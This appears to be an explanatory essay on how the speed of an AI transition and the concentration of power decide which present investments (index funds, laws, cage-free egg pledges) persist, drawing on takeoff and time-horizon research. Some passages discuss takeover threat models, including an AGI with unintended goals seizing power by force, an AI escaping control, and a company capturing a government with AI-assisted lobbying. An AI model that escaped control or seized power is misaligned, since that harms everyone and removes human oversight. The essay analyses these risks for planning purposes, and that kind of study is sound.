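# How the speed of an AI transition and the concentration of power decide which present investments last

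## What do takeoff speed, polarity and persistence mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many people who study AI expect it within years or decades, and some of them already arrange their money and careers around it. The transition is the period in which the world goes from roughly today's economy and politics to a world in which AI does most of the work. The chance that something built before the transition still does its job afterwards seems to depend on how quickly the change comes and how many actors hold power at the end of it.

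A donor with a million dollars and a few free years could put the money in an index fund and give it away once she knows more. She could pay for a campaign for a law requiring outside testing of AI companies' models. Or she could live on the money and take a job at an AI company, hoping to influence its largest decisions. The fund fails if shares stop giving their owners a claim on anything worth having, the law fails if the government can no longer enforce it, and the job fails if another company ends up making the decisions. To judge which plan she should expect to outlast the AI transition, she needs some view of that transition, and the usual terms for describing one are ambiguous.

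### Speed of ability and speed of effect

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to vastly greater ability or effect. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modelled the economics of AI, separated the two in the *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023). One is how fast AI systems improve as they approach and pass human intelligence, and the other is how fast their impact on the world grows.

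Ability and effect need separate measures. For ability, Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published a summary of Davidson's work, highlighted the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson tentatively estimated this time at about three years, or half a year on aggressive assumptions and sixteen years on conservative ones. Davidson measured effect by economic growth, for instance the time the world economy takes to go from growing 5% a year to growing 20%.

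AI's effect on the world can arrive more slowly or more abruptly than its abilities. Regulation, safety worries or a shortage of physical equipment might keep very able systems out of most of the economy for decades. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited AI thinking applied to a fixed stock of technology and physical capital raises output only about fourfold. The effect would arrive far more abruptly than the abilities if rules kept AI from having almost any economic effect until an AGI with goals its makers never intended seized power by force. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do.

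Davidson thinks the speed of effect probably matters more and is harder to forecast. It affects the donor more directly, since courts and stock markets respond to what AI does in the world. The speed of ability affects her indirectly, through how much warning people get and who is ahead when the effects begin.

### Christiano's test, and why "slow" is fast

The best-known definition of a slow takeoff comes from a 2018 essay by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

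Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, compared with a recent rate of about 3%. The latest doubling of world output, which ended in 2019, took 19 years, and the fastest in Davidson's historical table took 15. So even the slow case includes a doubling nearly four times as fast as any in that table.

The test depends on the shape of the acceleration, specifically whether growth is drastic before it becomes extreme. By that standard, economic acceleration has nearly always been "slow". AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports a search through estimates of world output for any doubling that came without an earlier doubling in four times as many years or fewer. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, where the figures are sparse. The same page gives the scale from philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*,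 on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff lasting several years can therefore be slow by Christiano's test and moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Steady technical progress can also fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI may barely register in world output until it is close to transformative, and Christiano answered with a simple model. In the model, AI substitutes perfectly for people, so world output is human output, set at 1, plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 0.01 to 1, which nearly doubled the total by itself. Ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI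 output instead grows tenfold every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 0.125 to 1.25. AI added only about an eighth to the world economy over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout.

Christiano gave a fast takeoff on this test a 30% chance in the original essay and raised that to 40–50% in the reply, with most of the probability on cases close to the boundary. Christiano also expected some real-world frictions to slow takeoff, mainly that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone.

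Others doubt that output is the right thing to watch, because there may never be a year of spectacular growth to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk, made this argument in response to Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects regulation and bureaucracy to hold back the use of AI, so that growth stays near 5% a year until an AI powerful enough to bypass them abruptly ends the world.

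The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes the broader objection that planners care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to change how things turn out, and that this point could come years before or after output accelerates. A political or military takeover might need only a few very expensive copies of an AI, while speeding up the whole economy needs new factories and cheap systems in every industry. Rival governments might also hoard their best AI, which would then never show up in GDP. Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff by whether, before the point of no return, smaller failures have given warning, many different projects are near the frontier, and the public has grasped the risk.

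Davidson concedes part of this objection. Economic signs may appear long after dangerous abilities do, so the report relies mostly on measures of ability. How much the objection matters depends on the investment. Economic output is close to what the owner of an index fund cares about, but it is a poor guide for someone who has spent money to get a law passed, because control of a state can change hands in a year of ordinary growth.

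### Timelines are a different question

A timeline is a forecast of when the transition begins, while takeoff speed describes how long it then takes. People often confuse the two, partly because "slow takeoff" sounds like a prediction that AGI is far away. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", because a smooth takeoff may well be quicker in calendar time than a sharp one.

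In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses a thought experiment to separate timelines from takeoff speed. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in physical fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. People who share this timeline can still disagree about how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will then make in each calendar year. Believers in a fast takeoff expect centuries' worth within months or less, once AI has finished improving itself. Believers in a slow takeoff think that the loop of AI improving AI also needs automated factories and chip plants, so the change is more gradual, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. A third group expects science to go modestly faster or just keep up its present pace.

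Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk belong to the third group, which expects AGI very soon but a transformed world only much later. These two expectations are consistent, and together they assume that bottlenecks outside the AI, such as laboratories, permits and habits, will set the pace of change.

Timelines and takeoff speed influence each other, but the sources disagree about the direction. Cotra expects people who believe in slower takeoffs to have longer timelines. Davidson notes that, for a given AGI training requirement, a faster takeoff implies a later AGI, because the weaker systems before it did less to speed up the work. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes a view, which it links to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely. The timeline determines how long the donor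 has to prepare, and takeoff speed determines how long she has to change her mind once the transition is under way.

### How many actors hold power

Polarity is the number of actors who hold decisive power during and after the transition. The outcome is unipolar if there is one such actor and multipolar if there are several. The actors may be states, companies, groups of people or AI systems. Some authors count more narrowly. For example, *The polarity problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, considers only how many artificial superintelligences will shape the future.

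The extreme form of a unipolar world is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The idea is much broader than dictatorship. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. Bostrom even counts a moral code that enforces itself everywhere, and stresses that a singleton may contain great variety, as a liberal democracy does. This matters for the donor because a singleton might or might not maintain property, courts and contracts.

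A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chooses. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose now. Such an advantage is an ability, while a singleton is a state of the world, and either can exist without the other. A holder might refrain from using its lead, though *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls it implausible that several groups in turn would all refrain. A singleton could also form without anyone having such a lead, if states slowly agreed to pool their sovereignty.

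A crowded AI market does not make the world multipolar, because dozens of firms can sell AI even if one government could overrule them all. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, argued in a 2026 paper that one or two actors may find it harder to dominate the AI industry, but that forecast concerns supply chains and sales.

Speed and polarity are also separate questions. Davidson expects a faster takeoff to leave less time for AI to spread and so, other things equal, to leave fewer relevant actors. But in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, where a leading AI and a follower take equally long to take off, the takeoff time cancels out. The follower's lag and the time each side needs to prepare an attack or a defence determine the outcome.

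### What it means for an investment to last

A present investment is anything people build or buy before the transition for the sake of its later effect. There are five broad classes:

- capital, such as shares, land and computer chips
- governance, meaning laws, treaties and the bodies that oversee them
- norms, including the values that companies train into AI models
- relationships with people who may hold power later
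- research

An investment persists if it still has the kind of effect the investor wanted once the transition is over. A donor's investment in a testing law would persist if a new government repealed the law but copied its testing rules into a replacement, but not if the law remained and no one could enforce it.

A reset is a transition after which earlier differences in some arrangement no longer affect outcomes. Wealth resets if people who owned a lot before the transition have the same prospects afterward as people who owned nothing. Resets can be partial. For example, a transition might wipe out differences in wealth but leave differences in citizenship as important as before.

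Lock-in is an event after which the range of likely long-run outcomes for some feature of the world is much narrower. The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes this definition from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), points out that things can keep changing after lock-in. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change a great deal, but which country won could still shape the long-run future. The more recent *Beyond Existential Risk*, also from Forethought, defines lock-in more strictly, as making a distribution of power, values or institutions effectively permanent.

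The same event can cause both reset and lock-in. A conqueror who abolishes every existing constitution and imposes a single new one has reset constitutional law and may have locked in its replacement. Persistence is a less demanding standard than the one in MacAskill's essay, which concerns effects that last a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future. The donor's law would persist if it still worked ten years after the transition.

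### Four transitions and a common view

Combining speed with polarity gives four kinds of transition. In the table, speed means speed of effect. A transition is "fast" if most of the change arrives within a year or two and "slow" if it takes a decade or more, so Christiano's slow takeoff falls near the quick end of "slow".

| | One actor holds decisive power | Several actors hold decisive power |
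|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | One company's AI improves itself for a few months, after which the company can dictate terms to every government. | Three states reach the same abilities within weeks of each other, and each can defend itself against the other two. |
| **Slow** | Over thirty years, frightened by a war fought with AI weapons, states hand their main powers to a world government. | AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and today's large states remain the large states. |

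The common view concerns two of these cells. It holds that funds, laws and institutions survive a slow transition with many powers, somewhat weakened, and that a fast transition under one power resets them. On this view, the donor should buy the fund or back the law if she expects the slow, multipolar world. If she expects the fast, unipolar one, the fund and the law are worth little, and perhaps only the post at the AI company is worth much.

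The common view is much less useful for the other two cells, where speed and polarity have opposing effects on whether investments last. Those cells are also the ones that could show which of the two factors matters more. Writers on AI have tended to neglect the fast, multipolar cell in particular. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, most plausible scenarios with short timelines end in a single centre of power, either because governments absorb the AI companies or because one AI escapes control.

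The common view may be wrong even about the two cells it covers. Bostrom's tolerant singleton might leave much of what exists now in place. On the other hand, Davidson observes that a slower takeoff gives weaker AI systems more time to transform the world before AGI arrives, which may favour building up general influence over making specific plans such as the donor's law.

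## Why would speed and concentration of power decide what survives?

An investment lasts only if, after the transition, the thing invested in still exists, someone with power still honours or uses it, and it is still scarce or relevant enough to matter. The speed of the transition and the concentration of power affect all three conditions, though not always in the direction people commonly assume.

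### Three ways for a promise about eggs to fail

More than 2,700 companies have pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens, most of them by 2025, according to Open Philanthropy. Animal charities spent years winning these pledges, and most of the benefit was to come in the decades after the deadline. Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025) examined how much of that benefit would survive AI in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, which the charity Anima International had requested. Its conclusions are rough judgements, because both mainly work on AI and they spent about three days on the review.

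Vaintrob and West divide the future into two eras. The "normal(ish)" era is today's world adjusted for trends people can already see. In the "transformed" era, AI has upended almost everything. They expect little about the world to be the same by 2035, though they acknowledge that AI progress might stall. They doubt that McDonald's would keep a cage-free pledge in the transformed era.

One reason present investments might not last is that McDonald's, or eggs and cages, might no longer exist. Vaintrob and West expect some new technology to outcompete farmed animals, as tractors outcompeted oxen.

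The company could also survive but drop its cage-free pledge, as some companies have done even in ordinary times. Walmart and Kroger backed away before the 2025 deadline, and Target waited until it could blame bird flu and high egg prices. Chick-fil-A now calls its own transition uncertain, though McDonald's and Starbucks have completed theirs, according to Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge*. Aldi's Polish stores are now fully cage-free, ten years after the pledge, as *EA organisation updates thread April 2026* (2026) reports. In a comment under the review, West notes that a 40% rise in egg prices gave companies enough cover to abandon their pledges. A company managed by AI in a radically changed world would have a much better excuse to do the same.

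Finally, McDonald's could keep its promise and it might make no difference. West suspects that a company able to run restaurants without people would soon find something more profitable than battery cages, and possibly crueller. Michael St Jules, another commenter, describes a happier version, in which people become so rich that the extra cost of cage-free eggs stops mattering to them, and the switch happens without a pledge. Whether capital stays relevant depends mostly on scarcity, since a share in a chip factory is worth little if chips are nearly free.

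### How speed affects each condition

The faster the transition, the more technology changes during the life of a single commitment. Most companies gave themselves a decade to go cage-free, according to The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026). Barns last longer. A commenter on *Consider advocating for furnished cages instead of cage free* argues that a producer who invests millions in one housing system is committed to it for about 20 years. Normally, a barn built this year would still be producing eggs for much the same customers when it wore out. But if AI produces a century's worth of agricultural research in those 20 years, both the barn and the cage-free pledge it was built to meet may be obsolete long before the barn wears out.

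A fast transition also outpaces slow human processes. *The future will be weirder than that* quotes a thought experiment by Kokotajlo about someone who lives through England from 1520 to 2020 at a hundredth of normal speed, so that five centuries feel like five years. The state religion changes three times in what feels like a season. If this person promised to do something within ten years of their own time, a thousand years of history would pass before the deadline. Kokotajlo assumes AIs that think and act a hundred times faster than people, and a smaller ratio would weaken the effect. But pledges are enforced through processes such as audits, lawsuits and elections, which take months or years because people carry them out.

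Institutions also need time to find a new basis for an arrangement when the old one weakens. Ten US states have passed cage-free laws, according to The Humane League, so a company there is still bound if it drops its pledge. In a slow transition, campaigners could make similar changes, for example by pressing a company's new owner to adopt the old pledge or by rewriting it for a new type of farm. In a transition lasting a year, they would probably not finish in time.

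Two considerations favour the fast transition. One is that people's tastes may change more slowly than their technology. Michael Dickens, another commenter, predicts that a decade after transformative AI, whatever people have will differ from McDonald's as much as McDonald's differs from anything medieval. St Jules replies that values change mainly because new generations replace old ones, so ten years is too short for tastes and habits to shift much. Customers who grew up with McDonald's would still be alive and might still want it.

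Risk also accumulates over time. A pledge has a 50% chance of surviving a one-year transition that carries a 50% risk of destroying it. It has only a 12% chance of surviving a twenty-year transition that carries a 10% risk each year. The yearly risk in the slow transition would have to be about 3.4% for the chances of survival to be equal. A slow transition is therefore safer for pledges only if it lowers the yearly risk by enough to make up for the extra years.

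### How polarity affects them

An arrangement is safer if many parties must agree to scrap it. A world government could cancel every cage-free pledge with one decision. If five powers each held a veto over a change, and each independently had an even chance of favouring it, it would pass only about 3% of the time.

Cage-free pledges don't have this protection, because any company can abandon its pledge alone. Once one does, others find it easier to follow, as Kroger followed Walmart. Even if five companies each had a 90% chance of keeping their word and decided independently, there would be only a 59% chance that all five did. So extra parties make an arrangement safer when undoing it takes joint consent, as with a treaty that only a unanimous vote can amend, but less safe when any one party can undermine it.

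Rival powers that trade or fear war also have reason to keep shared rules on contracts, borders and inspections, because each wants to hold the others to them. An actor with decisive power can give orders instead. It may keep courts and property because they help run a large economy, but no outsider can force it to. Rivalry protects only the rules that the powers need among themselves, and a promise about hens seems unlikely to be one of them.

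Competition works against anything that costs more than it earns. Vaintrob and West point out that cruelty-free farms struggle without outside support, so making farmers care more about animals would change little. They suspect that the same pressure might eliminate animal-friendly AI systems if concern for animals made those systems less effective. A single secure power faces less of this pressure and can keep an unprofitable arrangement if it wants to.

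In two of the four kinds of transition, speed and polarity therefore have opposite effects on whether an investment lasts. In a slow transition under one power, campaigners have decades to adapt the pledge, but the ruler can end it at any time. In a fast transition with several powers, no one can abolish the pledge everywhere by decree, but the rivals have little time to negotiate replacements for failing arrangements and strong reasons to drop expensive ones. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the investment. A procedure for settling disputes between the powers might do better in the fast, multipolar case, while a costly promise with no powerful beneficiary might do better under a single ruler who happens to like it.

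### A simple model of obsolescence

Suppose an investment has a chance *h* of becoming obsolete in each year before the transition, which begins after *T* years. Let *s* be the probability that the investment then survives the transition itself, which depends on the scenario. The chance that it persists is

(1 − *h*)^*T* × *s*

If an investment has a 10% chance of failing each year, it has a 90% chance of still working after one year and an 81% chance after two. Its expected effect falls to half after about 6.6 years and to 35% after ten. If the transition begins then, the investment's chance of persisting also depends on *s*, its chance of surviving the transition. With invented values for *s* of 60% in a slow, multipolar transition and 5% in a fast, unipolar one, the investment has a 21% chance of persisting in the first case and about 2% in the second.

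Vaintrob and West also use 10% a year as a simple example, but their figure includes the chance that the transition arrives, and they set survival through it at about zero. Using their figure and then multiplying by *s* would count the transition twice.

They also redraw a curve by Saulius Šimčikas, whom Anima International paid to estimate the cost-effectiveness of its work in Poland. Šimčikas assumed that commitments have a 1.5% chance of losing their relevance each year until 2049, 2.5% from 2050 to 2150, and 1% after that. The causes include global catastrophes, cultured meat and unforeseen shocks. These rates, based partly on intuition and partly on forecasts, give a median of 37 years of relevance, compared with nine years in the redrawn curve.

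Vaintrob and West call their version oversimplified and do not strongly endorse it. The footnote to the curve only links to a calculation, and the review describes the curve as a very rough allowance for deeper transformations. The curve cannot be a flat 10% a year from the start, because that would give a median of 6.6 years, and a median of nine years would require a flat 7.4%.

Such estimates differ in large part because people make different assumptions about how many pledges would survive the transition. Suppose that ordinary causes account for 1.5% a year, as in the early part of Šimčikas's curve, and that the transition accounts for the rest of the 10%. The transition then has about an 8.6% chance of arriving each year. If no pledges survive it, the median life of a pledge is 6.6 years. If half survive it and then face only the ordinary 1.5% a year, the median rises to about 15 years,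 even though the forecast of when the transition comes is the same.

AI timelines also matter. Vasco Grilo, who in 2025 favoured a forecast of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, preferred to discount effects by 3% a year. At that rate, an effect takes almost 23 years to halve.

Assuming a constant yearly risk is a simplification. A comment under Šimčikas's article cites research on more than 800 US state policies that voters decided in close referendums since 1900. Passing a referendum made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force, even a century later, and the yearly risk of losing a policy fell over time. So *h* may be lower for an old law than for a new one, at least until the transition.

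The model also leaves out what would have happened anyway. Šimčikas multiplies the relevance curve by the difference a pledge makes, which is the share of hens that are cage-free with it minus the share that would be cage-free without it. This difference shrinks over time, mostly because the European Union may ban cages, perhaps around 2055. With this adjustment, the estimate for a typical pledge is 26 years of impact, even on the original curve.

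### Should effects after the transition count for zero?

Vaintrob and West propose that advocates count any effect after the transition as worth about zero unless they have a specific and compelling reason to expect it to persist, even when the stakes are very large. Vaintrob and West are also wary of relying on the values trained into today's AI models.

Their two grounds for this are that most present methods will stop working and that effects that do carry over are about as likely to do harm as good. West's example is the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which gives all beings a right against harmful changes to their genetic structure. If it became permanent, it might prevent people from engineering farm animals to feel less pain, even though it sounds friendly to animals. The worry about harm seems weaker for cage-free pledges, because if hens and cages still exist,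 hens are presumably still better off outside the cages. The case for counting the pledges' value as zero therefore rests mostly on the claim that they won't last.

Lewis Bollard, who funds work on farm animals, challenged that claim with six scenarios for 2050:

1. No physical humans are left.
2. People survive but eat entirely different food.
3. People eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's.
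4. The world changes radically and McDonald's survives.
5. AGI turns out to be about as important as the internet.
6. There is no AGI.

Bollard thought the pledge could hold in the last three worlds and did not find them obviously less likely than the others. But two of the three have no transition, so they are good reasons to use a lower yearly discount but are not evidence about what survives a transition. Only the world in which McDonald's outlasts radical change tests the rule.

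Dickens gave rough odds of 65% for no physical humans, 15% for entirely different food and 15% for no AGI. That leaves at most 5% for McDonald's surviving a transition, or about 6% of the cases in which one occurs. Rounding to zero makes little difference at these odds, but it would matter a great deal for someone who gives Bollard's fourth scenario a 30% chance, because the benefits could last for decades. West's reply to Bollard was also milder than the rule, since West claimed only that people shouldn't assume by default that a pledge keeps its value.

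The transition may be only partial. Vaintrob and West assume a single shift for simplicity, but they accept that change may be gradual, that agriculture may move faster or slower than everything else, and that some places may stay recognisable, as Amish communities have. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that factory farming could not persist alongside transformative AI, because an AI able to build self-replicating space probes could easily make meat more cheaply than animals do. This is a strong argument about what AI could do, but a weaker one about how soon farms, laws and diners would follow. The essay responds that there is no obvious way for the politics of 2026 to keep any force after AGI, but it offers little evidence about how quickly that force would disappear.

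A gradual transition would still put present investments at risk. One commenter on *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near term AGI* expects many of the methods that work for advocates today to fail if AI changes the world massively over five to ten years, even without an intelligence explosion. But a gradual transition would weaken the case for using one cut-off date for everything. Risk would rise at a different rate for each arrangement, so it would be wrong to assume that the slower-changing ones would have no value after that date.

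Vaintrob and West give examples of the specific reason they ask for. US law instructs the Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products, and they fear that rules like this, perhaps enforced by AI, could keep factory farms running after people have stopped eating meat. They also mention US dockworkers who are still paid under union contracts, though machines now do the work. In both cases, a legal duty and an organised group that profits from it keep the arrangement going after its original purpose has gone, but a voluntary pledge about hens has neither.

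## Does a fast transition leave one actor in charge?

A fast transition makes a single winner more likely, because a lead of a few months is a bigger advantage when AI improves quickly. But rivals who start with equally capable AI can stay equal at any speed, and a leader must still turn better AI into control over people and resources before the others catch up. A slow transition can also end with one actor in charge if that actor keeps its lead for long enough.

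### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose AI ability doubles every *d* months, and one company is *L* months ahead of another. The leader's AI is then more able than the follower's by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measure a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), they estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, if one developer is six months ahead of another, its best model has a time horizon 3.2 times as long. On the older trend, a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026), it would be 1.8 times as long. If AI took over AI research and time horizons began to double every month, the same six-month lead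 would make it 64 times as long.

A model with 64 times the time horizon isn't 64 times as capable in any general sense. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Estimates of the doubling time are more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, tried several ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

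The formula also assumes that both companies improve at the same rate, but a leader might use its better AI to speed up its research. Suppose that any company's pace doubles once its AI reaches a certain level, and the leader gets there six months before the follower. A year after reaching that level, the leader has made 24 months of progress beyond it, measured at the old pace, and the follower has made 12. At one doubling per 3.6 months of old-pace progress, the gap has grown from about threefold to tenfold, although the follower is still six months behind by the calendar.

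### Why better AI is not yet power

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment on how much a better model helps its users. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, some with Anthropic's Fable 5 and others with the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That would be a large advantage for a research team, but a company with that advantage would still have to obey its government.

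Anyone who wants to control a country needs some mix of weapons, money, legal authority and obedience, and AI could supply these at very different speeds. AI that excels at hacking or persuasion might be useful within days, but a drone army needs factories. If the factories take two years to build, a rival six months behind the leader can have its own army six months after the leader does. The leader's advantage is decisive only if it can win within those six months or stop the rival from building.

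A runaway lead in AI research is one of the two main drivers of extreme concentration of power. The other is the automation of work, which could concentrate power even if nobody had a lead. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse to shoot, stall or strike. Loyal AI systems would let rulers do without them. Income would also move from workers to the much smaller group of people who own capital. Even if three states were equally strong, each could end up under the control of a handful of people.

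### Which inputs AI progress depends on

Whether a fast transition favours one actor depends partly on what makes it fast. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three ways AI could speed up its own improvement: by writing better AI software, designing better chips, or, with robots, building more chips. They expect AI to automate the software work first and chip production last, with each new feedback loop adding to the earlier ones.

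| Type of explosion | Work that AI automates | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, possibly a single US company |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Many months to fit out factories and print new chips | About 75% | The same owners, plus chip-industry firms in places such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands |
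| Full-stack | All of this, plus building and running chip factories | Years to build factories | About 90% | A much wider industrial base, probably including China and the Gulf states |

The percentages are rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They depend on whether doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. If it does, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Otherwise, progress jumps when AI takes over the research and then slows. For software, Forethought cites an estimate that output doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of cognitive effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, twice the effort gives a 2.3-fold improvement, which is just enough for progress to accelerate. At 0.4, it gives only a 1.3-fold improvement, and progress slows after the initial jump.

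A software explosion is the most sudden of the three and needs the fewest participants. A company that already owns the chips would not have to wait for a factory in Taiwan or bargain with a mining firm in Chile. Speed and concentration both follow from needing few inputs that other people control, which is probably the best reason to expect them to go together.

However, a fast transition can also leave power divided among several actors. In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, progress doesn't accelerate until AI and robots run the whole chain from mines to chips. The explosion starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 but eventually becomes extremely fast, because there is so much room to grow. Many countries would already be involved by then, so they could continue to share power. In the "bumpy" scenario, a software explosion increases AI's effective computing power about a thousandfold and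 then slows. The leader would gain a sudden advantage but then face a long wait for chips and factories, and suppliers could use that time to demand a share of control.

### How a slow takeoff could still produce a winner

Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) treated the ability to take over the world as separate from the abrupt takeoff that people usually assumed would produce it. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued against the view that a gradual takeoff rules out a winner. People who hold that view expect AI to spread like industrial technology, rivals to always be only slightly behind, and coalitions to form against any front-runner.

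Kokotajlo imagined an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. During the original one, a 30-year technological lead was plausibly enough to dominate the world. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion to the speedup, between four months and three years would be enough. Companies fairly often have leads of that length today, and one that kept its discoveries secret might stay ahead for a few years.

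The 30-year figure is open to doubt because technology depends on its surroundings. If the German army of 1939 had been moved back to 1910, it might soon have collapsed without the trade and supply networks it relied on. But Kokotajlo later found the mistake in another claim, that a leader could keep its lead, and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

A lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose a field produces 12 ideas a year and the leading company has 36 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If the field starts producing 120 ideas a year, the same 36 ideas put the company less than four months ahead. The lead it needs to dominate and the lead it has have both fallen tenfold, so it is no closer to domination than before.

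The repaired argument depends on how much of the progress is the leader's own. Kokotajlo compares two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars that enter a motorway slip road three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, the time gap shrinks dramatically, as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. Kokotajlo concludes that the more widely progress is spread, the less likely a decisive lead is. A single company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still gain a decisive lead.

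Christiano accepted part of this. He thought a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and would need less time to do so as progress accelerated, but he did not think a company could gain such a lead. Kokotajlo replied that a company need not fight a government if it can take one over from the inside with AI-assisted lobbying and activism. Neither side offered much evidence on whether that would work. The answer greatly affects how many powers remain, because a company that captured a government would also control its army.

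### What keeps rivals close

Leaders find it hard to keep their methods secret, and they also have reasons to sell what they make. A company that keeps its best AI to itself loses revenue, and a competitor that sells may outgrow it. But selling a model also lets rivals train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), an investor's newsletter, says Chinese companies stayed close to the US frontier for two years by distilling American models, smuggling in Nvidia chips and renting others abroad. In November 2026 the US government and the American AI companies moved to block all three.

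A rival could immediately erase a lead by stealing the leader's finished model, though it might have fewer chips to run it on. But spying may not speed up as much as research does. If stealing a model takes a year and ability doubles every 3.6 months, the leader's newest model will be about ten times as able as the stolen one. One commenter on Kokotajlo's review made a similar point. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive lead more likely than in earlier accelerations, but doubted that it fully offsets the automatic shrinking.

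Nuclear weapons protect a rival even when its AI is much worse. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its weapons at once. The guests in a podcast interview by Luisa Rodriguez think AI might improve the odds, but that it would still be extremely hard to be nearly certain of success, because nobody can rehearse the attack against the real target. A 95% effective strike on a country with 300 warheads would still leave it about 15 to fire back. The guests think cyberattacks may be the most likely way around this, since even bunkers 700 metres underground depend on digital networks to pass on orders. Nuclear deterrence does nothing to stop a company from gaining control of its own government, so it does much more to keep several states in existence than to keep power spread out within them.

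### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

AI models are progressing very rapidly on the tests that METR can score automatically. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Models have done less well on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

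OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how often AI agents complete real research tasks inside the company without anyone stepping in. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from about 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may come from staff learning what to delegate.

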